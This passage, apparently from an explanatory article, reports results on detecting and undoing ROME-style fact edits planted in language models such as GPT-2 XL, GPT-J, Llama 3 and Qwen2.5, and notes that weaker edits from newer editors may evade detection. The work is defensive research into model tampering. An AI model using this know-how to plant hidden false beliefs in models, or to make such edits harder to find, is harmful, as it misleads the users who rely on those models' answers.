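ROME's changes are so strong that they tend to appear among the largest parts. Removing up to 15 of these parts restored the original next token for 94% of edits to GPT-2 XL and 80% of edits to GPT-J and Llama 3, but only 63% of edits to Qwen2.5, where about a quarter of the planted answers remained.

Youssef and colleagues ran their main tests on single ROME-style edits, though they report that their approach extends to other editors and to several edits at once. The approach depends on edits standing out from the rest of the matrix. Newer editors make weaker changes so that edits last longer and do less damage, and those changes may be harder to find. Both approaches also need access to the model's internals, but people who use a model through a company's website see only its answers. *Has this Fact been Edited?*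 lists detection from outputs alone as future work.
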